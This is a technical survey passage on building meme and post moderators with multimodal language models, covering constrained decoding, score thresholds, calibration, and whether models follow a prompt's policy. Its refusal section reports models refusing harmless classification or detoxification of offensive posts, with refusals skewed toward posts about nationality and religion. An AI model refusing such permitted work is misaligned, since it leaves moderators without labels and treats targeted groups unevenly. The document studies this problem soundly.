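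The label-token score has the same limitation, because it is the same calculation with "Yes" and "No" as the only valid tokens. A developer with access to the original probabilities can record Z with each label and send posts with a low Z to a human reviewer. A low Z doesn't always mean the model would have refused, because it may just have been likely to start its answer with another word, such as "This".

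The change at each step can be measured as −ln Z, which is 1.61 in the example and only 0.02 when Z is 0.98. The sum of these values over all the tokens in a reply is called the projection tax.

### The dispute over accuracy

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (March 2026) attributes both the projection tax and distorted answers to a low Z. It proposes letting the model write a draft without the constraint, then adding the draft to the prompt and generating the final answer under the constraint. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the share of correct answers in strict JSON from 15.2% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model and from 49.4% to 73.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Like step-by-step reasoning, the draft lets the model work through the problem before it answers.

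*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model reason freely and applies the format constraint only when the model reaches the answer. The table gives accuracy on joining the last letters of several words, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Free text | Constrained from the start | Free reasoning, then constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 41.9 | 28.0 | 70.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 9.3 | 39.0 | 58.4 |

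Constraining the output format from the start lowered Llama's scores and raised Gemma's, but both models scored far higher when they could reason first. Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt, with standard deviations of up to 12 points in the constrained runs.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026), from October, proves that a constraint can't lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. Let Y* be the correct answer, P(Y*) its probability without the constraint, and Z₁ to Z_T the values of Z at each of its T tokens. With the constraint, its probability is

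P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the result is never smaller than P(Y*). The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, that the model has the same prompt and preceding text in both cases, and that only an exact match to Y* counts as correct. The conclusion also holds if software always picks the most probable token, since blocking other tokens can't change a reply that was already valid.

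The theorem is consistent with the gains from drafting. It compares answers with and without a constraint after the same text, whereas the drafting experiment compares constrained answers after different texts, because a draft changes what comes before the answer. The condition about the format also matters for Llama's loss. If a model would normally reason its way to the correct answer, a format that allows only the answer rules out that whole reply.

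The theorem is also less reassuring for moderation because it counts a refusal and a wrong label as equally bad, while a platform can send a refused post to a moderator. In the refusal example, if the post is hateful, the constraint raises the chance of the correct answer from 5% to 25%, as the theorem predicts, but it also raises the chance of wrongly clearing the post from 15% to 75%.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on maths, science and logic problems, separating the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML, and 55.7% when software also enforced the format. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. Enforcing it raised the share of replies in a valid format from about 56% to 92%.

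The researchers gave credit for any right answer they could find in a reply, even if the reply broke the format. Because of this scoring difference, the small loss from enforcement is not necessarily a counterexample to the theorem.

Having the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but this takes two requests per post. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only specified a format. However, when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy in maths fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. This didn't happen with JSON, which its developers had probably trained it to produce. All of these models have since been replaced, but JSON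 is still a sensible default for a developer who hasn't tested other formats.

### Tests on images

Those experiments used text, and none was about moderation. Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *You May Speak Freely*, tested constrained decoding on images, asking three open models to identify birds, flowers, aircraft, cars and food in seven datasets. In their method, the model first answers in free text, then uses constrained decoding to pick a category from that answer without seeing the image. The table gives average accuracy.

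| Model | Constrained from the start | Short free answer, then constrained | Open free answer, then constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5VL-7B | 39.5 | 49.1 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 37.0 | 40.5 | 45.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 17.1 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

In the first two columns, the prompt asked for the name only. Removing this instruction raised accuracy by a further five to seven points or so (last column). As in the text experiments, both the request for brevity and the constraint reduced accuracy.

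The researchers also tested a prompt that didn't match the constraint. When software forced Qwen to output a species name and the prompt asked for the species only, it identified 40.1% of the birds. With the same constraint but a prompt that just asked what species was in the picture, accuracy fell to 0.9%, barely above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species. A model answering the open question would probably begin with a phrase such as "The bird in this image". If software blocks that opening, the choice of species depends on the tiny probabilities left for the species names. A developer who enforces a format should therefore also describe it in the prompt.

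The researchers also had the models rank images for each category, either by the probability of "Yes" to a question such as "Is this a [name]?" or by their two-step method. The two-step method was usually better, but all three models ranked cars better using the probability of "Yes".

These results may not carry over to memes. Choosing between two labels is much simpler than choosing among hundreds of similar names, so the constraint should hurt the answer less. But a picture of a gull is unlikely to provoke a refusal, so the test doesn't cover cases where the constraint hides a refusal. Running the same comparison on a labelled set of hateful memes would test both points.

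### When software can't read the reply

Without a constraint, some replies won't fit the format, as happened with several older models in tests on memes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured how much this can distort a score. They asked models to choose one name from a list of 1,000 image categories. Models sometimes answered with a name that wasn't on the list, which earlier studies had counted as a mistake. Matching each such answer to the most similar name on the list raised accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7% for LLaVA-OneVision, from 63.9% to 66.7% for Qwen3-VL, and from 75.4% to 76.4% for GPT-4o. The problem didn't occur when models had only four choices.

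Matching answers to labels by similarity is riskier in content moderation, because opposite labels can look alike. "Not hateful" contains "hateful", so a simple text search could record a harmless verdict as a violation. An answer such as "offensive" could be close to "hateful" in meaning and still describe a post that the policy allows. It is safer to accept a short list of exact variants, such as "Yes", "yes" and "Yes.", and treat everything else as unlabelled.

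*InGuard* (2026), a project on safe image generation, handles bad output from its image-labelling model by retrying failed requests, extracting JSON from any surrounding text and checking that each value is within the permitted range. It runs the model at a temperature of 0.0001, so the model almost always chooses the most probable token. Retrying can help if the connection failed, but if the model itself wrote the bad output, an identical request will probably produce it again. Changing the prompt or enforcing the format is more likely to work.

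A reply can also fit the format but contradict itself. In the format that *Omni-UBench* uses, a reply could combine "safe" with the category "Hate Speech". Software can prevent this by permitting a harm category only after "unsafe", but this would also hide the contradiction. A developer who allows the combination and counts how often it appears can find posts that are difficult for the model to classify.

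### Label wording and labels of several tokens

The words chosen as labels can affect the classification. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) point out that a model choosing between "good" and "atrocious" will lean towards "good" because it is a more common word. Their main subject is the bias against long labels, which arises because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

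The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for a two-token label is the square root of their product. But this can favour long labels too much, because later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones. To illustrate the problem with two invented memes, suppose "hateful" is one token and "not hateful" is two.

| | Meme A | Meme B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "hateful" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
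| Probability of "not" | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "hateful" after "not" | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Product for "not hateful" | 0.27 | 0.095 |
| Geometric mean for "not hateful" | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| "Not hateful" under constrained decoding | 0.60 | 0.25 |

For meme A, the product favours "hateful", while the geometric mean and constrained decoding both favour "not hateful". For meme B, the geometric mean slightly favours "not hateful", even though the model gave "hateful" three times the probability of "not". Constrained decoding depends only on the first token here, because only one continuation is valid after "not".

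Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take the geometric mean and divide it by the label's score on empty or meaningless inputs. CLUE corrects for the wording of a question in a similar way. In text tests with five labelled examples, their method raised macro F1 by about seven to nine points over the next best method. The gains were largest with many long labels, and the correction made results worse on two datasets with only four or five labels. For a yes/no decision, it is simpler to choose single-token labels, such as "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B".

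*Koa-decision* (2026) assigns a single token to each label at the time of use, so the model answers in one step, however long the label names are. The method works with images as well as text, but it requires a model fine-tuned for it.

### More than two labels, and an "unsure" option

A scale can record differences that a yes/no answer loses. *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of image generators, has Qwen3-VL rate each picture as 0, 1 or 2 for each kind of harm. A rating of 0 means no meaningful visual evidence, and 1 means weak, ambiguous, symbolic or contextual evidence. The researchers then count both 1 and 2 as harmful. Counting 1 as harmful is cautious when testing whether a generator avoids unsafe pictures, but a platform that removed everything rated 1 would take down many ambiguous posts.

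*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a training dataset of 1.5 million items built from 746,000 images, uses a five-level ordered scale and a continuous risk score. It has separate ratings for images, users' requests and chatbots' responses. The researchers derived some of the levels from disagreement between annotations, which they treated as information about where an item falls on the scale. With ordered levels, a platform can remove posts at the top, review those in the middle, and move the boundaries later without classifying everything again.

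Models can overuse an "unsure" label when they are given one. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true/false logic questions that all had a definite answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Using an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" instead of "Unknown" had a similar effect, and one model's explanation described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four choices had little effect.

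When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and re-asked the questions that the models had answered that way, the models got about 66% right, compared with about 79% on all the questions without the option. The researchers treat the 66% as evidence that the models could have answered these questions, though the lower score shows that they were harder than average. The published averages imply that when "Unknown" was available, about 91% of the models' other answers were correct. The researchers count every "Unknown" as a mistake, but a moderation team might welcome a model that handles two thirds of posts more accurately and passes on the rest.

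Whether that is practical depends on volume. A platform can't have people review a third of a million posts a day. These results come from logic puzzles, and the share of "unsure" replies could be quite different on memes. Before adding an "unsure" option, a developer should count how many posts it would send to reviewers, and how many of those the model would otherwise have got wrong.

### Setting a threshold on label-token scores

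A score lets the developer choose the size of the review queue directly. It also separates the ability to rank posts by risk from the ability to put the cutoff in the right place, whereas a label combines them.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, studied this in 14 small open multimodal models. In one test, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Between "SAFE" and "UNSAFE", Qwen3.5-2B gave "UNSAFE" a probability of 8.5% for the first scene and 26.9% for the second. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe, because both scores were below 50%. LFM2.5-VL-3B gave 1.8% and 70.4%, so it ranked and labelled both scenes correctly.

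Most of the 14 models ranked scenes better than they labelled them. For the two that ranked best on this dataset, a better cutoff would have closed 32% to 45% of the gap between ranking and labelling. Most of the rest came from overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes, which no cutoff can fix. The dataset's unsafe pictures are usually larger, so a rule based only on image size is right 82.3% of the time. This flaw may affect the results, though the two train pictures are similar in size.

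A cutoff of 0.5 can fail badly on moderation tasks too. In Paschalides and colleagues' study, SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B was asked directly about real social media comments and given a definition of hate speech, and its macro F1 was 0.220. Labelling every comment hateful would have scored 0.196, so the model must have flagged nearly all of them.

Setting the cutoff without labelled data, for example at the average score of a batch of posts, worked less well when unsafe scenes were rarer. On the dataset with the trains, it recovered about 66% of what the best cutoff would have gained when half of the scenes were unsafe, but about 31% when only 10% were. On another dataset with 10% unsafe scenes, it did worse than leaving the cutoff alone. Harmful posts are rarer still on most platforms, so a developer needs some labelled posts to set a cutoff. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses 200 hate-speech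 comments to choose the cutoffs for sending comments to a person, then tests them on 1,000 others. If harmful posts are rare, a random sample of 200 might contain only a few, so the sample would have to be larger or include extra harmful posts.

The right threshold also depends on the cost of each mistake. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives the formula

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm)

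If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for removing a post is 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2. Human review adds a third option. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a miss and 0.3 for a review. For a post with a probability p of being harmful, the expected loss is 4p if it stays up and 1 − p if it is removed. Leaving it up has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.075, removing it does when p is above 0.70, and human review does in between.

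This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of posts scored 0.70 are harmful. Yadav took a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and tested it on 142,658 comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who found it toxic. With the costs above, software would automatically remove comments the model scored at 0.97, but on average only 49% of raters had called those comments toxic. Recalibrating the scores on human-labelled comments halved the average error on ordinary traffic.

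Scores can still be useful for ranking even when their values are wrong. *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B classified memes from Hateful Memes and MAMI more accurately when it gave its answer a higher probability. Mei and colleagues found that the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B was badly calibrated when it explained its verdict before giving it, with an average gap of about 52 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

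### Asking the model how confident it is

Some commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but users can request a probability in the reply. In their prompt for classifying memes, Van and Wu requested a short explanation, a label, and the probability from 0 to 1 that the meme is hateful. The model generates this number as ordinary text, so it doesn't have to match the probability the model assigns to the label.

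Stated probabilities from recent models can be quite accurate. Yadav collected them from 14 commercial models, using 56 comments. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of toxic comments ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With so few comments, small differences between models mean little. The cheap model's internal probabilities had a gap of about 16 points on the same comments, but the models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of stated and internal confidence. Getting both numbers from one model on the same posts would be more informative.

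In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give a probability for each possible answer about a text, including "unclear" for hate speech. For all three models, these probabilities were closer to the distribution of human votes than the model's top answer alone. The probabilities also helped estimate how the amount of hate speech differs between platforms, as long as the researchers corrected the estimates with a sample of human labels. Without that correction, the probabilities did better than plain labels in only five of nine comparisons across all their datasets.

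A model can be confident in an answer that people would disagree on. The cheap model in Yadav's study was often very confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided human raters, and its uncertainty was almost uncorrelated with theirs (−0.04). Asking it about six specific problems, such as threats and insults, and measuring its uncertainty on each gave a correlation of 0.60. But the original confidence was better for choosing which comments to send to a person when the aim was to avoid serious mistakes. A platform may therefore need one signal to find controversial posts and another to decide which removals to check.

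## What happens when the model refuses to classify?

Developers train language models not to produce hate speech, gore or sexual material, but a moderation system has to send them such material to classify. Given a hateful meme, a model may reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", as if the user had asked it to write one, which leaves the system without a label for the kind of post it is most important to find.

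A system can fail to produce the right label in three ways. The model may decline to classify the content, or the provider's separate filter may block the request or the reply. In systems where one model describes the image and another classifies the description, the description may leave out the harmful detail, so the label is based on a milder version of the image.

### When the model itself declines

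Judging whether a joke is racist is a harmless task, even though the material may be harmful. A model that doesn't distinguish this from the harmful task of writing a racist joke will refuse both.

Safety training concentrates on harmful tasks, so recent models often carry out harmless tasks even when the content is harmful. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, found that even GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro often translated or summarised harmful text. They consider this a safety gap and want models to stop doing it. Moderation developers need models to process harmful content, at least to label it, though the study didn't test labelling.

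OpenAI's February 2025 rules for its models also distinguish between producing material and working on it. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the models may transform restricted material that a user supplies, such as sensitive personal data, but not sexual content involving minors. Labelling a post reproduces less of it than translating it does, so these rules give a model little reason to refuse most moderation requests.

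Models have refused harmless tasks involving offensive text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 30B, to remove the toxicity from offensive posts while keeping their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the dataset. These rates are only a rough guide to refusals in moderation, because they include replies that completed the task but added a moral lecture, and because rewriting a post is a different task from labelling it.

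### When a provider's filter blocks the request

A provider's filter is a separate classifier that checks the prompt, the reply or both. It applies the provider's categories instead of the platform's policy, and it may block a hateful post even though the prompt only asks the model to classify it.

Filter settings differ between providers. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the classic version of its Foundry service, describes filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. By default, they block medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and replies. Any customer can restrict blocking to high severity, but customers need approval to turn the filters off or to use the "annotate only" setting, which reports the severity without blocking anything and would suit moderation well. Customers can't choose a different filter for an individual request that includes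 an image.

Google's settings are more convenient for moderation. According to *Safety settings*, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but protections against core harms such as child endangerment are always on. *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*, a Google guide last updated in September 2025, tells developers to turn the adjustable filters off so that they don't interfere with moderation. It also says not to use Gemini to detect child sexual abuse imagery, for which Google offers separate tools. Anthropic also documents content moderation as a use of its Claude models and supplies a prompt template.

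A filter on replies is unlikely to block the word "Yes", but it could block an explanation that quotes the post. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes one such filter on Google Cloud, which looks for sensitive personal information and can't be changed by developers. If a post reveals someone's home address and the model repeats it as evidence, the filter may remove the whole reply, including the label. Asking for the rule number instead of a quotation avoids this.

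Software also has to detect refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals the model writes as ordinary text from classifier interventions, which arrive as successful responses with a special stop reason. The table compares both with Google's filters.

| What happened | What the software receives |
|---|---|
| Claude declined | An ordinary text reply |
| Anthropic's classifier intervened | A successful response with the stop reason "refusal" |
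| A Gemini API filter blocked the prompt or reply | An error with the code 400 and no content |
| A Google Cloud filter blocked the reply | A response with no content and a reason such as "SAFETY" |

A program that monitors only errors would miss three of these four cases. If it also removes a post only when it finds "Yes" in the reply, it will leave the post online whenever it misses a refusal. Anthropic also warns that after a refusal, later messages in the same conversation will keep failing until the developer resets the conversation, which is a good reason to send each post in a separate request.

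### When a description leaves out the harm

Softened descriptions are harder to notice than refusals because the system still returns a label. Suppose a model describes a photograph of a man with a fatal head wound as "a man lying on a pavement". A second model, which receives only this sentence, reasonably labels it harmless, and the platform clears the photograph.

Pan and colleagues used direct questions to get fuller descriptions of the people in memes. Such questions should also work for wounds, nudity or weapons, provided the model answers. Refusal counts don't include descriptions that leave out these details, but a developer can find them by comparing the model's descriptions with a sample of images that people have labelled harmful.

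### The GPT-4o mini study

Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, examined refusals on the Hateful Memes dataset in September 2025. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024, but the study shows how much refusals can affect a result. Its prompt defines a hateful meme as one that attacks or demeans a protected group, then sets five steps:

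1. Describe the main elements, people and actions in the image.
2. State the literal meaning of the text.
3. Explain how the image and text interact, and whether the combination is hateful.
4. Give a confidence percentage.
5. End with "Hateful" or "Not Hateful" on a new line.

The researchers took 500 memes from the training set, 497 of which were valid, and sent the model each image with its caption as separate text. They couldn't parse ten of the replies. Of the remaining 487 memes, the model refused to classify 144, or 30%.

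To find out what had triggered the refusals, they sent each of the 144 images again without the separate caption, asking the model only to analyse the content of the image. They attributed the original refusal to the image if the model refused again, and to the text if it didn't. The refusals split evenly, 72 to 72. The images that the model refused again included a picture of Adolf Hitler, but also a popular meme format with Leonardo DiCaprio, a Pride parade and a photograph of Ethiopian Jews. One of the refusals they attributed to text involved a harmless caption about the "evolution" of Indians after 15 August 1947, the date of India's independence.

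Selvanayagam and Kurti conclude that two filters, one for images and one for text, block memes before the model can process the image and text together. If so, the system makes the same mistake as a program that checks a picture of a skunk and its complimentary caption separately.

The evidence for this is weak, however. A meme's image normally includes its caption as pixels, so the image-only test probably still contained the words. The researchers never tested the text alone, so a refusal triggered by the combination would count as a text refusal. The second request also dropped the instructions about hateful memes, which could have changed the outcome. They sent each image only once, although models can respond differently to the same input. If the model had refused half of these images at random, the split would have looked the same.

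The study doesn't show that there was a separate filter, either. The refusals were ordinary sentences such as "I can't assist", which the model could have written itself after considering the whole meme. A better test would keep the original prompt, replace either the picture or the caption with a neutral one, and repeat each version several times.

In the published counts, the system flagged 113 of 125 hateful memes, a recall of 90%, and 104 of 362 harmless ones. The researchers describe these results as excluding refusals, but the two groups add up to all 487 memes. According to their appendix, they scored every refusal as a "hateful" verdict with 90% confidence.

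Of the 217 "hateful" verdicts, 144 were refusals, and the model answered "Hateful" only 73 times. Its own answers therefore correctly identified at most 73 of the 125 hateful memes, a recall of no more than 58%. At least 31 of the refused memes were harmless, because there were 104 false alarms and at most 73 could have come from the model's answers. Between 28% and 78% of the refused memes were hateful, compared with 26% of all the memes, so a refusal may have been almost no evidence of whether a meme was hateful.

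### How refusals change the score

Suppose a model receives 500 memes, refuses 100 and labels 340 of the other 400 correctly. Its accuracy is 85% on the memes it answered and 68% if refusals count as errors. If it had answered all 500, its accuracy would have been at most 88%.

Precision and recall can change even more. Suppose 120 of the 400 answered memes are hateful, and the model correctly flags 90 of them but wrongly flags 30 others. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 refused memes are hateful.

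| Treatment of refusals | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Counted as errors | 68% | 50% | 56% |
| Counted as "hateful" | 76% | 59% | 81% |
| Counted as "not hateful" | 80% | 75% | 56% |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting refusals as "hateful" raises recall by 6 points and lowers precision by 16, because 60 harmless memes become false alarms. If 90 of the refused memes had been hateful, rather than 40, the same rule would have raised precision to 82%. The precision score therefore depends partly on which memes the model refused to classify.

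Whether to treat a refusal as a violation also depends on how common harmful posts are. Suppose a model refuses to classify half of all harmful posts and 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 98% of the refused posts are harmful, so treating refusals as violations looks sensible. On a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, only about a third of the refused posts are harmful, so removing them all would mostly remove harmless posts.

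Researchers in other fields have handled missing answers in opposite ways. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of linguistic analysis, scores blank answers as zero, including six from Claude Fable 5. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) removes refusals to edit offensive posts, to avoid bias. In moderation, if people will review the refused posts, leaving them out makes more sense than counting them as errors, but the accuracy then needs to appear next to the share of posts the model answered.

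### Why refusals aren't random

In the rewriting experiment, Im and colleagues found that the refused posts were generally more toxic than the average for their dataset. Swearing mattered less than toxicity, and on one dataset only about a fifth of the refused posts contained any. The refusals were therefore not a random sample of the posts, and leaving them out could distort the results.

Refusal rates also varied with the target of the post. The researchers divided each category's share of the refused posts by its share of the whole dataset, so a ratio above 1 means the category is over-represented among refusals. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. If a classifier has a similar pattern, dropping its refusals removes many of the posts about nationality and religion from the test, so the score is a weaker measure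 of how well the classifier detects those kinds of hatred.

Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, found an even larger difference in text-only tests of bias. They asked three small open models about people with mental health conditions, described as either American or North Korean. When asked how it would feel in social situations, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. This isn't a moderation task, but it shows how much refusals can depend on the choice of model.

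Comparable counts for the leading models of 2026 on hateful memes are hard to find, but *The LALA Benchmark* shows that missing answers can cluster on certain items. In a second run with several versions of each question, Claude Fable 5 failed to answer 47 times, including on every version of three questions. The records don't fully explain these failures, so they may not be refusals.

Missing answers that cluster like this can make comparisons between models misleading. If one model refuses the hardest memes and another attempts them, the first can have higher accuracy on the memes it answers without being better at classification. Comparing them only on memes that both answered is fairer, but it doesn't measure how well they classify the memes that either one refused.

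### Detecting and handling refusals

Searching for typical phrases is an unreliable way to count refusals. When Kashif and colleagues first searched the replies to their second set of questions, they found only 71 of the 91 refusals. They missed the other 20 because those replies spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the search term had a straight one. All 20 were replies to North Korean prompts, so missing them reduced the apparent difference between the nationalities from a ratio of 1.76 to 1.15.

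Their search also treated any reply shorter than 50 characters as a refusal. That can work for long answers, but in moderation it would count even a correct "Yes" or "No" as a refusal. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* uses a language model to identify refusals instead, because its authors found this more accurate than matching keywords. With fixed labels, it is simpler to check whether each reply that isn't a permitted label came from a refusal, a filter or a formatting mistake.

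Some replies contain an objection followed by an answer, such as "I can't repeat this language, but the meme is hateful." Kashif and colleagues recommend recording these replies as a separate category. Moderators may still be able to use the label, but counting these replies separately shows whether a change to the prompt has made the model more likely to object.

Forcing the model to output a label removes the visible refusal, but it doesn't show that the model can judge the post. Anthropic recommends retrying a refused request on a different model because the same one will usually refuse again. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of unnecessary refusals, used Mistral-7B, a less restricted model, to help check its labels because safety-trained models were expected to reject the prompts.

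The posts that the main model refuses are an unusual mix, probably with more toxic material and more posts about particular groups. A fallback model needs to be tested on these posts, because its accuracy on ordinary posts is a poor guide to how well it will handle them. Posts that both models refuse can go to human moderators, with the refusal rate recorded for each type of harm and each targeted group. Without these rates, posts about one religion or nationality could be waiting much longer for a decision, and the accuracy score would not show it.

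## Does the model follow the policy in the prompt or its own idea of harm?

A photograph shows a hunting rifle on a kitchen table. The correct label is "unsafe" under the policy of an online marketplace that bans pictures of guns, but "safe" under the policy of a forum for hunters. A model that answers "unsafe" for both is applying what it learned about guns in training rather than the policy in the prompt, even though its label for the marketplace is correct.

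An ordinary test set can't show whether a model follows the policy in the prompt, because each item has one correct label and most of those labels agree with common ideas of harm. A model can score well without using the policy. A better test keeps the same image, changes the policy so that the correct label changes, and checks whether the model's label changes to match.

Guard models are especially prone to this failure because developers usually train them on a fixed list of harms. A picture of a gun then has the same label every time it appears in training, so the model can learn to predict the label from the gun without using the policy. *SingGuard* calls this a shortcut and warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will adapt to it.

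### Testing one change at a time

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (March 2026) experimentally varies the policy, using five that range from permissive to restrictive. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, has 62 pairs of images, each with an original and an edited version. Some of the policies resemble the harm categories of OpenAI or Llama Guard, and others cover a specific domain, so they differ both in what they prohibit and in how finely they categorize it.

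This design allows two comparisons. The first keeps the policy fixed and compares two versions of an image that differ only in the edit, so the model has to detect a visual detail. The second keeps the image fixed and changes the rules, so the model has to read them. A model can do well on the first comparison and poorly on the second.

The researchers also trained models on one policy and tested them on others. *SingGuard*, which summarises the results, reports that models trained on a fixed policy overfitted to its rules and did worse when the policy changed. SafeGuard-VL, which the researchers trained to base its verdicts on the policy, transferred better to new policies. The benchmark has only 62 pairs, each worth 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

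SafeGuard-VL also did fairly well in SingGuard's own comparison on six ordinary image datasets, with an average F1 of 0.789 against 0.715 for the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. But those datasets have fixed labels, so the comparison doesn't test whether either model can adapt.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) made a much smaller change to the policy, using text only. For each unsafe item, it deleted only the rule that the item broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with thinking mode on. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to accept custom policies, switched in only 36%.

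The policy did affect the models' labels. When all the rules were deleted, all three versions of DynaGuard labelled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard evidently needs some rules in the prompt before it flags much, but it often flags an item even when the rule that item breaks is missing. Some of these failures may be excusable, since an item that breaks a deleted rule may arguably also break a similar one still on the list.

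### PolicyShiftBench

*PolicyShiftGuard* (July 2026) applies the test to images on a larger scale. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 cases built from 265 images and 28 policies, so each image appears in about 7.5 cases on average.

Software computes the correct labels. Each image has a list of attributes describing what it shows, and each policy has an executable rule that turns those attributes into a label. If the attributes of the rifle photograph are "firearm visible: yes" and "person holding firearm: no", a rule against any visible firearm returns "unsafe", while a rule against people holding firearms returns "safe". The model under test has to produce the same labels from the picture and the written policy.

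The benchmark's Policy Shift Score (PSS), the share of opposing policy pairs in which the model gets both verdicts right, covers every combination of a forbidding and a permitting policy. For a single image, it therefore equals

PSS = (share of forbidding policies judged correctly) × (share of permitting policies judged correctly)

Suppose two policies forbid an image and two permit it, which makes four pairs. The table compares PSS, as a percentage, with F1 for several sets of verdicts.

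| Model's verdicts | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" under all four policies | 0.67 | 0 |
| "Safe" under all four policies | 0 | 0 |
| One forbidding and one permitting policy wrong | 0.50 | 25 |
| One permitting policy wrong | 0.80 | 50 |
| All four right | 1.00 | 100 |

A model that flags everything gets a respectable F1 but a PSS of 0, as in the earlier example with 100 images. The third row has a lower F1 but a higher PSS because the verdict changed when it should have in one of the four pairs.

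PSS is strict. In the fourth row, one wrong verdict out of four makes two of the four pairs fail. A model also scores low if it does badly on only one kind of policy. If it judges all the forbidding policies correctly but only a tenth of the permitting ones, its PSS is 10.

The table below compares the average PSS of three commercial models, random guessing, and PolicyShiftGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model that the benchmark's developers trained for this task.

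| Model | Average PSS |
|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 |
| Random guessing | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 |

Random guessing gets a PSS of 25 because each of the two verdicts has a 50% chance of being right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower, but not necessarily because it misread the images. A model that gives the same answer under both policies always gets exactly one verdict right, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%, the same as guessing, but its PSS is 0, however well it recognises what the picture shows. The researchers conclude that existing models often recognise risky content without reliably following a changed policy.

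People judged the cases with 88% to 90% accuracy. This can't be compared directly with PSS, but it can be used to estimate a range for human PSS. If people were equally accurate on the paired cases, their PSS would be between 76, if every mistake fell in a different pair, and 90, if the mistakes always fell two to a pair. The trained model is therefore a little below human performance, and the commercial models are far below it.

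The developers of all three commercial models have since released newer ones. Majumdar and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, but the versions of Bluesky's policy they used permit the same content and differ in how much they explain. Their study therefore doesn't show whether these models would change how they classify content if a platform reversed a rule.

### What the benchmark leaves out

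PolicyShiftBench's labels depend on the accuracy of the attributes, which other models annotated. Each image is used with many policies, so if the annotating model overlooks a hand on the rifle, the image may get the wrong label under every policy that depends on whether someone is holding the rifle. A tested model that makes the same mistake would score higher because of it. The human results suggest that most labels are sound, but they don't show how many of the remaining disagreements come from annotation errors.

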